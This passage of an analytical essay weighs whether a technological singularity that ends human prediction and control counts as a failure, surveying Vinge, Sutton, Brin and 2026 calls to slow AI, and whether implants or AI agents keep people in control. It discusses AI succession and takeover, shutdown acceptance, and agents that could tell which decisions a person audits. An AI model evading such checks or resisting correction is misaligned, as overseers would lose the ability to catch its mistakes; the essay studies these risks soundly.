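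Naam rejects the word "singularity" because he thinks a mind twice as intelligent as a person's could not make itself infinitely intelligent. He also thinks the word encourages magical reasoning, in which people dismiss illness, poverty and climate change as problems the singularity will solve. Dvorsky agreed that it was time to retire the word.

Naam doubts that AI would improve itself very quickly, because many computing problems grow harder much faster than computers grow more powerful. Suppose each city added to a delivery route doubles the work of finding the best route. A computer a thousand times faster could then handle only about ten more cities. This limits perfect solutions more severely than useful ones, since a delivery company can usually manage with a nearly optimal route.

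Naam worries about technology running out of control, and thinks spam and malicious software already have. He wants societies to become more resilient. Cheap genetic sequencing might help terrorists make a weapon, for instance, but it also helps doctors identify a new virus, which they could then fight with vaccines printed on the spot. Dvorsky had objected earlier in the debate that a superintelligence could hack defences such as firewalls and filters. Resilience requires that defenders survive the first attacks and have comparable tools, and Naam himself said that the technology must be "distributed right". Engineers fighting spam met these conditions, since they could improve their filters without anyone dying in the meantime.

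### Where the camps overlap and where they differ

Humanity+ treats Singularitarianism as a current within transhumanism, so the two camps overlap. Kurzweil belongs partly to both. He told More that his laws of technological evolution imply "at least" a Surge, and he called this the conservative view of the singularity. He also expects people to merge with machines, and told More in 2002 that they would enhance themselves through intimate connection with technology, though *Three AI Futures*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, presents the merger as a change he made in his 2024 book to give his idea more appeal. Kurzweil differs from More chiefly in believing that nobody can stop the process.

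Some people who expect a singularity want control as much as More does. Wood calls himself a singularitarian, yet he advocates "Singularity Activism" to steer AI development, and he takes a more cautious position on regulation than More does. Dvorsky hoped that researchers could find ways to control the path of AI before disaster struck. Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist writer, defines the singularity as a time when "humans, as we now are" lose any practical capacity for prediction and control. He thinks it would probably lead either to extinction or to our transformation into superhumanity. His definition leaves open whether the transformed people would regain control.

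The contrast is clearest between More's position and the kind of Singularitarianism that Yudkowsky developed between 2000 and 2004.

| | Singularitarians who plan for a superintelligence | Transhumanists who want a continuous change |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | As soon as it is safe, even if the change is sudden | Fast, but in stages that people can follow |
| Agency | People set the first superintelligence's aims, which then guide events | People keep choosing and correcting as they go |
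| Who is changed | Everyone, because a new kind of mind transforms the world | Those who choose enhancement, though their choices affect others |
| Success | A superintelligence that benefits everyone | More people able to live longer and shape their own lives |

The camps differ most over how many chances people will have to steer the future. Yudkowsky writes that the goals of the first mind able to improve itself may determine the future of all intelligence that originates on Earth. If he is right, people have one chance, and a movement that expects to correct its mistakes along the way may miss it. If improvement is gradual, there will be many chances, and people who focus only on the first superintelligence may neglect the choices that shape the future. The camps would also judge the same events differently. If medicine adds thirty healthy years to human life by 2060 and no superintelligence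 appears, More's project will have made great progress, while the one Yudkowsky described in 2000 will have failed.

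## The argument that losing prediction and control is a failure

More's Surge depends on people being able to choose a change, see how it turns out and choose again. A technological singularity would, by definition, end that ability. Someone who values it can therefore regard a singularity as a failure, even if the technology is impressive.

Opponents of a singularity often use words other than "failure". Maciamo Hay, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, calls it "extremely irresponsible" to allow one. Hay wants biotechnology to end disease and ageing, and brain implants and genetic enhancement to raise intelligence and empathy. But he thinks people can have all this without machines that improve themselves beyond human control. Vinge used the phrase "technical failure" for the opposite outcome, in which machines never match human intelligence.

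The case against a singularity can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. A good future has to be steered.
2. Steering takes enough foresight to compare the options and enough power to correct mistakes.
3. A singularity would take away both.
4. An unsteered future would probably be bad, and losing self-government is a loss even if the future turns out well.
5. So a singularity would be a failure, whatever its technology could do.

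### How much unpredictability the argument can allow

People who make this argument can easily overstate how unpredictable a singularity would be. In Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge, Bostrom pointed out that total unpredictability would leave nobody with a reason to try to make a singularity go well. It would also undermine the case for preventing one, because if what follows a singularity is completely unknowable, neither opponents nor enthusiasts have grounds to call it good or bad.

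Suppose today's world scores 20 and the world after a singularity could score anything from −100 to 100. If every score is equally likely, the average is 0, and a singularity looks like a bad bet. But if the best possible future scores 300, the average is 100, and a singularity looks like a good bet. Someone who knows nothing about the world after a singularity has no basis for choosing between these ranges, or for treating every score as equally likely, since that is already a claim about the odds.

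Hay writes that "we simply cannot know what will happen" and that this is why a singularity is so dangerous. Yet Hay also describes several outcomes, and judges that a machine that wiped out humanity would more likely be indifferent or misguided than evil. That judgement is reasonable, but it is inconsistent with total unpredictability.

If a singularity made the future totally unpredictable, we could not know that it would also take away people's control.

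The argument therefore requires the singularity to be only partly unpredictable. People must be unable to foresee which choices lead to which results, but know enough about the possible results to expect most of them to be bad. People are often in this position. For example, a driver who shuts her eyes on a mountain road cannot say which bend she will miss, but she knows she will probably leave the road, because it is narrow compared with everything around it. Someone who expects an unsteered singularity to go badly has to show that good futures are a similarly small share of the possible ones.

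### Whether successors could steer instead

Even if the future has to be steered, people might not have to do the steering. Moravec thinks of advanced robots as humanity's children, and believes that people should give the robots every advantage and bow out once people can no longer contribute. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on how machines learn from rewards, also welcomes successors. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that AI or AI-enhanced people will inevitably take over. He argued that humanity has no common government or agreed view of how to run the world, and that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and build minds smarter than humans. Over time, he said, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

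Even if this is right, it shows only that succession will happen. Sutton welcomes it because people can regard the machines as their offspring and be proud of them. In a speech in Edmonton, he urged people to approach AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" (BetaKit, *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*).

The comparison with children offers limited reassurance because children share their parents' biology and learn from them for many years, and designers can't count on either with machines. To produce heirs they could be proud of, designers would have to foresee what the machines will value and correct them if they start to go wrong, and a singularity would prevent both. The novelist David Brin, another contributor to the 1998 discussion, agreed that good parents want their children to surpass them. But he asked whether people could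 design artificial successors that think of themselves as human, or whether people would simply become obsolete.

Unlike children, machines might also evict the people who made them. Vinge mentions Moravec's scenario of slow change, in which "old-style humans get the earth" while machines compete fiercely everywhere else. People would then keep the earth only while the much stronger machines had some reason to leave it alone.

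Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed. This puts him closer to More than his talk of succession suggests, because people can agree to a change only if they have some idea what it involves and can refuse it. Sutton opposes central control of AI and prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. People could still steer change under such an arrangement, as shoppers and voters already steer societies without a central controller.

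Moravec and Sutton show that the first premise doesn't settle who should steer. Opponents of succession therefore have to argue either that machines would probably steer badly or that human steering matters for its own sake.

### Whether good starting values would be enough

If designers gave the first superintelligence the right values, people might never need to correct it. Yudkowsky's 2004 plan and Bostrom's track hypothesis both rely on something like this.

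A small error in aim matters more over a long distance. A ball thrown one degree off course misses its target by about 17 centimetres at ten metres and 17 metres at a kilometre. A walker who sets off one degree wrong can still arrive by adjusting her course along the way. The longer a superintelligence shapes the future, the more people need either to aim it perfectly at the start or to have someone who can correct its course later.

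A machine that adjusted itself could certainly correct mistakes about facts, such as a wrong prediction about a medicine. But it might fail to detect that its values were wrong, because it would judge its mistakes by those same values. Similarly, if a thermometer reads five degrees too high, taking more readings with it won't reveal the fault, and someone has to compare it with another thermometer.

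Hay distrusts built-in kindness for a different reason. Hay argues that to teach a machine what kindness is, its makers must also teach it the opposite, and a bug could then reverse its behaviour. The first step is weak, since a nurse can understand cruelty without wanting to be cruel. But the worry about bugs is reasonable, and people usually deal with possible faults by leaving room for later changes. The United States Constitution originally allowed slavery, but it also included an amendment procedure, which later generations used to abolish slavery.

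If designers got an AI's starting values exactly right, correction could be unnecessary. But they could not safely give up the power to correct the AI unless they also knew they had succeeded.

### Whether a singularity would take control away

Some critics doubt that people will ever face this loss. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued in 1998 that a simple "resistive term", the mathematical equivalent of friction, can turn any singularity into ordinary growth. He thought glitches and power failures would slow any group that raced ahead. He expected most people to take no part in a singularity and hardly notice it. The few who did would still need the others to do anything physical.

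His mathematical point is correct. If we add a small drag to the growth law W′ = W², giving W′ = W² − 0.001W³, and start from W = 1, W can never exceed 1,000. But it still reaches 500 after 1.005 units of time, barely later than the original formula reaches infinity, at 1 unit. Drag can therefore keep W finite without giving people much more time to react.

Benford's claim about physical needs matters more for control. Vinge replied that superhuman beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people who stayed behind. Hay's essay helps to show that this depends on whether robots can build hardware. A program can rewrite its own software, but it needs people or capable robots to build better hardware for it. People therefore keep some power over it until robots can do that work, and they can choose how much of the work to hand over.

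Bareis and colleagues object to arguing from such scenarios at all, because nobody can prove or disprove them. They cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's criticism of "speculative ethics", in which a writer starts with an "if" and soon treats the "then" as a pressing problem. They also ask whether the danger of runaway AI might be a "wishful worry", a problem that would be nice to have compared with the suffering that already exists.

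This is a good reason not to let a possible singularity crowd out present problems, but it does not refute the argument, which is about what a singularity would be if one happened. A collision at sea is a failure of navigation even though most voyages end safely. The low odds of a collision affect how much a captain should do to avoid one, but so does the fact that some precautions work only in advance. As Wood puts it, "once the singularity arrives, leverage is gone". If he is right, people who wait for proof that a singularity is coming may get it too late to act on it.

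### Whether an unsteered future would be bad

Hanson thinks people who fear losing control of the future imagine a control nobody has ever had. No generation has decided how its distant descendants would live or what they would value. Sutton takes a similar view in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an interview with Faggella.

Hanson is right about the long run. A farmer in the year 1000 could not have chosen the world of 2026, and might have hated much of it. But people in every century since then have been able to change some of what they inherited, even though they didn't know where those changes would eventually lead. A singularity would take that ability away from people altogether. Someone who shares Hanson's view can answer that artificial descendants would have it instead, but then the dispute is again about whether they would use it well and whether it matters that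 they are not human.

Societies have often become richer and healthier without anyone steering them towards a distant goal. That trend might not continue once machines can do people's work, if Kulveit and colleagues are right that economies and states served people largely because they depended on them.

A more direct reason to expect an unsteered future to be bad is that people need air, food, water and a narrow range of temperatures, and machines could do without most of these. A powerful mind that did not care about people could make the Earth unliveable for them without any ill will. This makes the range of good futures look narrow. But the future starts from a world that already suits people, and most builders of AI will be trying to make something useful, so it is not a random draw from every possible world. The premise that an unsteered future would probably be bad is plausible, but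 it depends on how well those builders will do, which nobody can yet reliably quantify.

In an essay for a 1996 science-fiction convention, which he attached to his replies to the discussion, Vinge imagined a gentler future with a worldwide network of minds that merge and divide as their tasks require, in which competition is "more a sharing in which the losers continue to participate". He noted that bacteria of very different types exchange genes, so losers as well as winners contribute to later solutions. When companies compete, few people die, and the knowledge of a failed firm often survives. He thought people fear that posthuman minds will treat them as people treat animals because they picture evolution as a fight in which the losers die.

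He admitted that this world would still be frightening, because it would undermine the idea of a lasting self. In one of his two examples, the employees of a bankrupt company go home and find other jobs, but in the other, a dead bacterium contributes only its genes. People could reasonably hope for the first kind of participation and dread the second, and he does not settle which they would get.

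### Whether standing still is deadlier

Brin thought humanity could achieve some form of singularity, destroy itself, or retreat into a traditional society that discourages bold exploration, and he considered the last two outcomes worse. Weapons of mass destruction were spreading to more countries and groups, so he believed people had to become saner and wiser quickly to survive. He called a singularity very likely because the alternative was too awful to accept, but that is a reason to hope for a singularity and does not make one more likely.

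A simple calculation shows the limits of his reasoning. Suppose a world that stands still has a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself each year, or 63 per cent over a century. Suppose also that a singularity would carry a single risk of 30 per cent and end the yearly danger if it went well. Going ahead would then be safer than standing still for 36 years or more. But if ten years of preparation could cut the 30 per cent to 10, waiting would be better. Humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the ten years and the same chance of surviving the singularity, or 81 per cent altogether, compared with 70 per cent if it went ahead at once.

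Brin's argument can seem to support two conclusions, that people cannot stay where they are forever and that they should hurry. These invented numbers show that the first can be true even if the second is false.

Vinge agreed that self-destruction was quite plausible, and suspected that people would later see the 1990s as a short pause before the weapons for it became widely available. But he warned Brin that a singularity could also destroy humanity as a side effect. Brin wanted a wiser society, and he attributed science, democracy and free markets to people's ability to hold one another accountable. A superintelligence that nobody could correct would be accountable to no one, so Brin's own reasons favour a change that people can still control.

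### A benevolent ruler whom nobody can dismiss

The other half of the fourth premise is that losing self-government is a loss even if everything goes well. To test this, suppose a superintelligence governs the world. It ends poverty, cures most diseases and settles disputes fairly, but nobody can overrule or dismiss it. Hay describes a similar utopia under a "Friendly AI", admits it is tempting, and still asks why people would want to surrender their destiny.

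One reason to refuse is that the ruler may not stay good. Suppose it has a 2 per cent chance of turning bad in any decade. If people can replace a bad ruler within ten years, they will have a bad ruler roughly 2 per cent of the time. If they cannot, the chance that the ruler has turned bad is 18 per cent after a century and 64 per cent after five centuries, and the bad government never ends. The power to dismiss a ruler is therefore valuable as insurance, even to people who never use it.

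To find out whether self-government matters for its own sake, we have to remove this risk by assuming that everyone knows the ruler will always govern well. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill asked what sort of human beings could develop under a good despot. He feared that people who never make important decisions would lose the ability to make them.

A sufficiently good ruler would understand Mill's point and leave many decisions to people. They could run their own cities and countries, make mistakes and learn from them, while the ruler stepped in only to prevent catastrophes. But they would govern themselves only with the ruler's permission. They would lose very little freedom if freedom means that nobody interferes with them, but all of it if freedom means that nobody, however kind, has the power to interfere with them at will.

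An individual citizen may have less at stake, since one vote among a hundred million almost never decides an election. People would mainly lose a power they hold together.

Losing self-government is a real loss, but other things can outweigh it. Many of us would accept a permanent ruler who could prevent most deaths and was certain never to abuse its power. The value of self-government therefore shows that a singularity would be a failure in one respect. To show that it would be a failure overall, whatever its technology could do, we also need good reason to fear that it would go badly. That fear is hard to remove in practice, because nobody knows how to guarantee that such a ruler would never abuse its power.

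### Helplessness and arms races

Sandberg warned that belief in a singularity can itself weaken people's control by making them feel helpless. Of the meanings of "singularity" he listed, he thought "transcension", in which people become something unknowable, was the most dangerous because it was the most overwhelming. Many discussions of it ended with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards. He compared this to religious believers ending an inquiry by appealing to the will of God.

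Hanson complained that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what lay beyond the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. The writer Damien Broderick, who reported Sandberg's warning in the 1998 discussion, added that people who put off thinking about the subject because it seems too frightening or too silly will lose their chance to influence it. His point also applies to opponents, because someone who is sure that a terrible singularity will come has as little reason to act as someone who is waiting for it to save them.

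Vinge thought people could still act. He wanted them to compare events with the scenarios they had imagined and take part as constructively as they could. He suggested watching for signs such as lasting unemployment caused by machines, as opposed to jobs moving from one industry to another. The slow transition he hoped for would give people more time to notice such signs and respond.

In the arms race that Vinge feared, two states spy on each other with better and better technology, each convinced that the first to achieve superintelligence will win for good. Sandberg doubted that any technology would give its first owner such a victory. The owner would have to detect rival projects in time, be far enough ahead to stop them all, and be willing to act even if desperate opponents struck back. The technology would also have to withstand both other technologies and simple methods such as hiding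 and infiltration. The United States built nuclear weapons first and still could not prevent others from building them. If Sandberg is right, the belief behind Vinge's arms race is false, but the race could happen anyway because states act on what they believe.

### Recent calls to slow down

Since October 2025, several groups have acted on parts of this argument, although they speak of superintelligence or automated research instead of a singularity. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Tens of thousands of people have signed it. The concerns listed with the statement include human extinction and losses of freedom, dignity and control.

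Even if scientists solved every safety problem and proved that a superintelligence would be a perfect ruler, the condition about public support would keep the ban in place until the public agreed to have one.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI will develop beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They noted that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

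*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes Microsoft's 37-page draft code, released in September 2026, which aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence. Microsoft intends the code to guide its models from 2027. The draft puts human control above capability and requires models to accept being shut down, which would protect people's power to correct mistakes. But this requirement helps only if training makes the models follow it, and the code applies only to Microsoft's in-house AI.

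*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued the same month that AI had begun to speed up its own development and could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Amodei thought that calls for a slowdown in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. In his view, studying the weak models of that period to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers far more, so he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. In the terms of the failure argument, he wants time to gain foresight while people can still correct mistakes.

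Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and people can build it safely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his announcement in this November essay that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, and Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

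The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, estimated the effects of these steps. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the Project's model to study the waiting periods separately.

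| Measure | Source | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Lifland | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |

The training delay has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. The waiting periods have more effect because they apply to one model after another, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. By these very uncertain estimates, a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both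 assessments can be right, since a company can lose much of its lead without slowing the whole field much.

Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants American companies to pause as soon as possible while their government seeks an international agreement. If China insisted on racing, he would want the companies to resume development as slowly as they could without losing the race. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed in July that countries delay superintelligence until 2040. Amodei also wants the United States to work with China on safety. But he and Lifland both think letting a rival win would be dangerous, and two governments that believed this about each other could end up in the race that Vinge feared.

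Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Anthropic for racing towards superintelligence while urging caution. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its competitors towards better safety practices, though he admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws others into a race on both safety and capabilities, and that its safety standards are still far too low.

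In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing 50 kilometres an hour, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He thinks the driver has to stop the car.

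The disagreement over slowing down depends on how far ahead the driver can see. With good brakes on a dry road, a car needs about 39 metres to stop from 90 kilometres an hour, 35 metres from 85 and 12 metres from 50, plus the distance it travels before the driver reacts. Slowing to 50 would save a driver who could see 30 metres ahead, but not one who could see only five. Amodei expects researchers to use the time gained by slowing down to see further, whereas Häggström thinks nobody knows where the edge is.

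## Whether enhanced people could stay in control

Many transhumanists hope that people can keep control of technology by becoming more capable themselves, through better brains or closer links with computers, in which case they might not need to slow its development. Enhanced people could then follow and correct machines that are more intelligent than people are today.

### Vinge's hopes and doubts about amplified people

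In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that every improvement in how people find and share information adds to their natural abilities, so they were already amplifying their intelligence without recognising it. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. He proposed several projects to take this further, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He also thought too much decision-support software simply gave users answers, and he wanted users to guide the software as well.

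Vinge had hoped that amplification would be clearly safer than pure AI, since people would take part in the change. By the end of the essay, he was sure only that it might give people more options. A reader of a draft had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have led people to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

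Vinge's comparison is a reason not to assume that a superhuman mind can be trusted just because it was once a person, but it doesn't show that artificial minds would be safer. Evolution also gave people affection for their children and a sense of fairness, which a mind built from scratch would lack unless its designers supplied them.

### The case for merging

Kurzweil was more confident. In his dialogue with More, he claimed that someone will always understand the changes under way, even if only a superintelligence. But this gives little reassurance that people would stay in control. Ordinary people would gain little if they could not influence the only mind that understood events. And even someone who understands events may be unable to control them, just as a passenger who is a trained pilot may know exactly why a plane is going down but be unable to reach the controls.

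In 2020, Elon Musk gave a blunter reason for merging with machines when he described the mission of Neuralink, the brain-implant company he founded in 2016, as "If you can't beat em, join em" (quoted in Stanford's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*). Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will find it hard to keep their grasp on the world unless humans and machines merge faster, and notes that Sam Altman thought in 2017 that such a merger was inevitable.

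Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, made merging part of a larger plan in a late 2023 essay. He later discussed the essay with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. He calls his philosophy "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including defence, decentralisation and democracy. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. His aim is to make the world safer without requiring anyone to trust a powerful central authority.

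Buterin did not think that defences of this kind would be enough against a superintelligence. One alternative was to let a single organisation control advanced AI. He ran nine online polls asking whether people would rather have one group monopolise the technology or have everyone wait ten years for it, and in all nine most people preferred to wait. The polls were small, and his followers are not a random sample. Another alternative was to have many competing AIs keep one another in check. He feared that the strongest would improve itself and pull ahead, and that even if the balance held, people might end up as the machines' pets.

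He expected someone eventually to build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, and he thought no group of people using tools with their hands could compete with it. He therefore proposed direct links between brains and computers, followed by biological improvements to the brain and perhaps uploading. In the near term, he wanted more software in which people and AI take turns, such as an image editor that lets an artist and a program revise a picture together. If people contribute at every step, they have less reason to leave the high-level planning to the AI.

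In a follow-up essay that Coinlive summarised, Buterin also proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally responsible for harm, and preparing a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial-scale computing hardware. According to Erdscribe, one of his aims for 2026 is that AIs should not push people into retirement. His plan is stronger because it does not depend on enhancement alone, since a pause could give people time to catch up.

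For enhancement to keep people in control, five conditions have to hold:

1. Enhancement arrives in time.
2. It keeps pace with the machines.
3. Enhanced people keep the values that made their control worth having.
4. Enough people share in it.
5. The enhanced person is still the person who was meant to be in control.

### Whether enhancement could arrive in time

Genetic enhancement is slow because children take time to grow up. If doctors learned tomorrow how to raise intelligence safely by editing an embryo's genes, a child born in 2027 would turn 20 in 2047, two years after Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. Even if countries delayed superintelligence until 2040, as the AI Futures Project has proposed, the child would be 13 when the delay ended. Treating adults would be quicker, but much of the brain's structure forms before birth and in childhood.

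Some ambitious implants would have the same problem. Vinge thought simply implanting a grid of high-bandwidth receivers in an adult brain would not work, because the brain would have no circuits ready to use it. He suggested implanting the grid while an embryo's brain was forming, and trying this on animals first. If the method ever worked in people, its first users would also need about twenty years to reach adulthood.

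Surgeons can already implant brain–computer interfaces, which read or stimulate brain activity, in adults. Vance's *The Merge* profiles Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, who moves a cursor by thought. UCLH's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports that surgeons at a London hospital implanted the device in seven paralysed people between October and December 2025. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that Neuralink had worked with more than thirty participants by November 2026. That month the American regulator allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage test of whether the still-experimental implant is safe and effective.

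Neuralink has given implants to fewer people than it told investors it planned to, according to ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*. It planned 11 implants in 2024 and 27 in 2025, but managed 3 and 16. It planned another 79 for 2026, and its November figure suggests it will miss that target by a wide margin too.

AI, by contrast, has advanced faster than forecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted, and Amodei says it has begun to speed up its own development. In January 2025, Buterin wrote that superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years, according to Bitcoinist. If it arrives around 2030, genetic enhancement will be too late, and brain implants will probably still be a medical treatment.

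### Whether people could keep pace

Implants also have to make people think faster, or at least help them direct faster minds. In *The unbearable slowness of being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that a person's behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so 10 bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, the estimate is an average over activities such as speaking, reading, typing and solving a Rubik's cube.

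The senses take in far more information than a person's behaviour expresses. Each of the six million cone cells in an eye sends out about 270 bits per second. Together they send 1.6 billion bits per second, which is 160 million times the rate of behaviour. A typist's brain reduces this to the few bits needed to choose the next key.

Brain implants already come close to the lower figure. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), most people without a disability use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second, and one Neuralink participant passed 10 within his first week. We can convert typing speeds to bits per second by assuming five characters per word and about one bit per character, since readers can guess most letters of English from the ones before.

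| Typing by brain implant | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed in a two-person trial, reported by Mass General Brigham | 22 | 1.8 |
| Speed reached by Neuralink participants | 40 | 3.3 |
| Neuralink's target, the speed of conversation | 140 | 12 |

These results are very valuable for someone who cannot speak or move. One participant in the two-person trial got only 1.6 per cent of words wrong, about as few as an able-bodied typist. Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, describes a patient whose implant produces speech in the voice the patient had before falling ill. But even if Neuralink reaches its target, its users will communicate only about as fast as people talk. Meister told Scientific American that even if Musk connected his brain to a computer, he could not communicate with it any faster than by telephone.

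More electrodes may not change this. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes how much brain activity a device can record from how fast a person can form and confirm intentions. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few real decisions per second, such as which face to turn. Trained movements, touch and the cube's mechanism handle the rest. A better implant can carry out each decision more quickly and reliably, but the person still has to make the next one. Jiang allows that the brain may form plans faster than the body can express them. Existing measurements cannot rule this out, because they all come from people acting through their bodies.

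A device could seem faster by acting on brain activity before the user confirms it. Jiang points out that a word may be active in the brain as one of several candidates, and that a person may prepare an action and then decide against it. If the device carries out the action anyway, it saves time by skipping the user's decision. Beyond a certain speed, then, the user can go faster only by giving up some control.

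Control may not need many bits, however. A ship's captain steers thousands of tonnes with a few short orders, and a person can stop a machine with one bit. At 10 bits per second, someone could choose among a thousand plans in one second. Understanding the plans well enough to choose takes longer, and whoever drew them up has already limited the options.

This also limits how much it would help to cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, as Buterin suggests. Suppose someone needs ten seconds to think about a machine's proposal and two to type an answer. A perfect interface would reduce the total from twelve seconds to ten. In those ten seconds, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster could do what would take the person almost three hours.

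Chess is an early example of how the human role in a human-computer team can shrink. Garry Kasparov played a match with computer assistance in 1998, and for some years a strong player with a program could beat the program alone. Programs have since become so strong that a player who overrules one usually chooses a worse move. The player can still decide to lose, or to play an opening for fun, but no longer contributes much to winning.

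Kurzweil would answer that people can add machine parts to their minds. But if these parts multiplied human intelligence millions of times, as he expects, the original brain would do only about a millionth of the thinking. People would have kept pace by becoming almost entirely machine. Whether they were still in control would depend on the new parts' goals and on whether those parts belonged to the same person.

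### Whether AI agents add to people's control

Anyone can already add to their abilities without surgery by giving work to AI agents. By Vinge's broad definition, this is intelligence amplification. It is much cheaper than an implant and improves whenever a company releases a better model.

An agent gives its user more control if she chooses its aims, can check its work and can take the task back. A small-business owner who could never afford an accountant may understand her finances for the first time because an agent explains them. If she later approves every payment without reading the explanation, the agent effectively decides where her money goes.

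Careful checking is difficult when there are so many decisions. Suppose her agents make 2,000 decisions a day, of which 1 per cent are bad, and she has time to examine 20 chosen at random. She will find a bad decision about once every five days. Over several months she can estimate how often the agents go wrong and change their instructions, so she keeps some control over their general conduct. But she will miss about 99 per cent of the individual mistakes. If the agents can tell which decisions she will examine, she may not even be able to estimate how often they go wrong.

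Existing AI agents can produce far more than one person could read. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files. A person reading one a minute for eight hours a day would have needed 146 days to read them all. People can ask other AI systems to read and summarise such records, but then they need a reason to trust those systems.

In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss the risk of relying too heavily on automated systems and suggest that learning and thinking for oneself may matter more as AI improves. This is sensible advice for an individual, but a company that followed it would face the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

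Vinge's symmetrical software may be a partial remedy. For example, a doctor could record a diagnosis before seeing the machine's and discuss any difference with a colleague. She would keep her skill and notice when her judgement differed from the machine's. Hospitals could afford this for difficult cases, though probably not for every routine one.

### Whether enhanced people would keep their values

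Even if enhancement arrived in time and kept pace, it could change people's aims. Vinge thought that a mind would have to grow to live forever, because one of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. But once the mind had become great enough and looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

His question has a hopeful answer in ordinary life, since most adults care about children even though they no longer think like them. Vinge hoped that if people became their own successors, their knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice. However, people who remember being weaker may not sympathize with those who still are. Some people who escape poverty become generous to the poor, while others conclude that anyone could have done the same.

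People's values can change without loss. They expect to care about different things at fifty than at fifteen, and Bostrom wants them to discover new values through careful exploration. But an enhanced person, like a superintelligence checking its own aims, cannot tell growth from damage by asking herself whether she approves of her new values. She could also approve of each of thirty small changes and still end up with aims she would have refused if offered them all at once.

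Other people might change her values deliberately. Buterin warns that brain–computer interfaces read from and write to people's minds, and he wants a security-minded open-source movement to lead their development instead of companies that keep their designs secret. Jiang compares a powerful implant to a probe that picks up emotions, preferences and half-formed intentions before the user chooses to express them. A manufacturer with access to this information could learn what persuades each user. If it could also stimulate the brain or update the software, it might influence users' choices without their noticing.

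### Whether enough people would share in it

Almost nobody has a brain implant of this kind today. If the number of users started at thirty and doubled every year, it would reach a million in 15 years and eight billion, roughly the world's population, in 28. Phones and software have spread faster, but unlike implants, they don't require brain surgery. During those decades, a small minority would be far more capable than everyone else, much as the reader of Vinge's draft feared.

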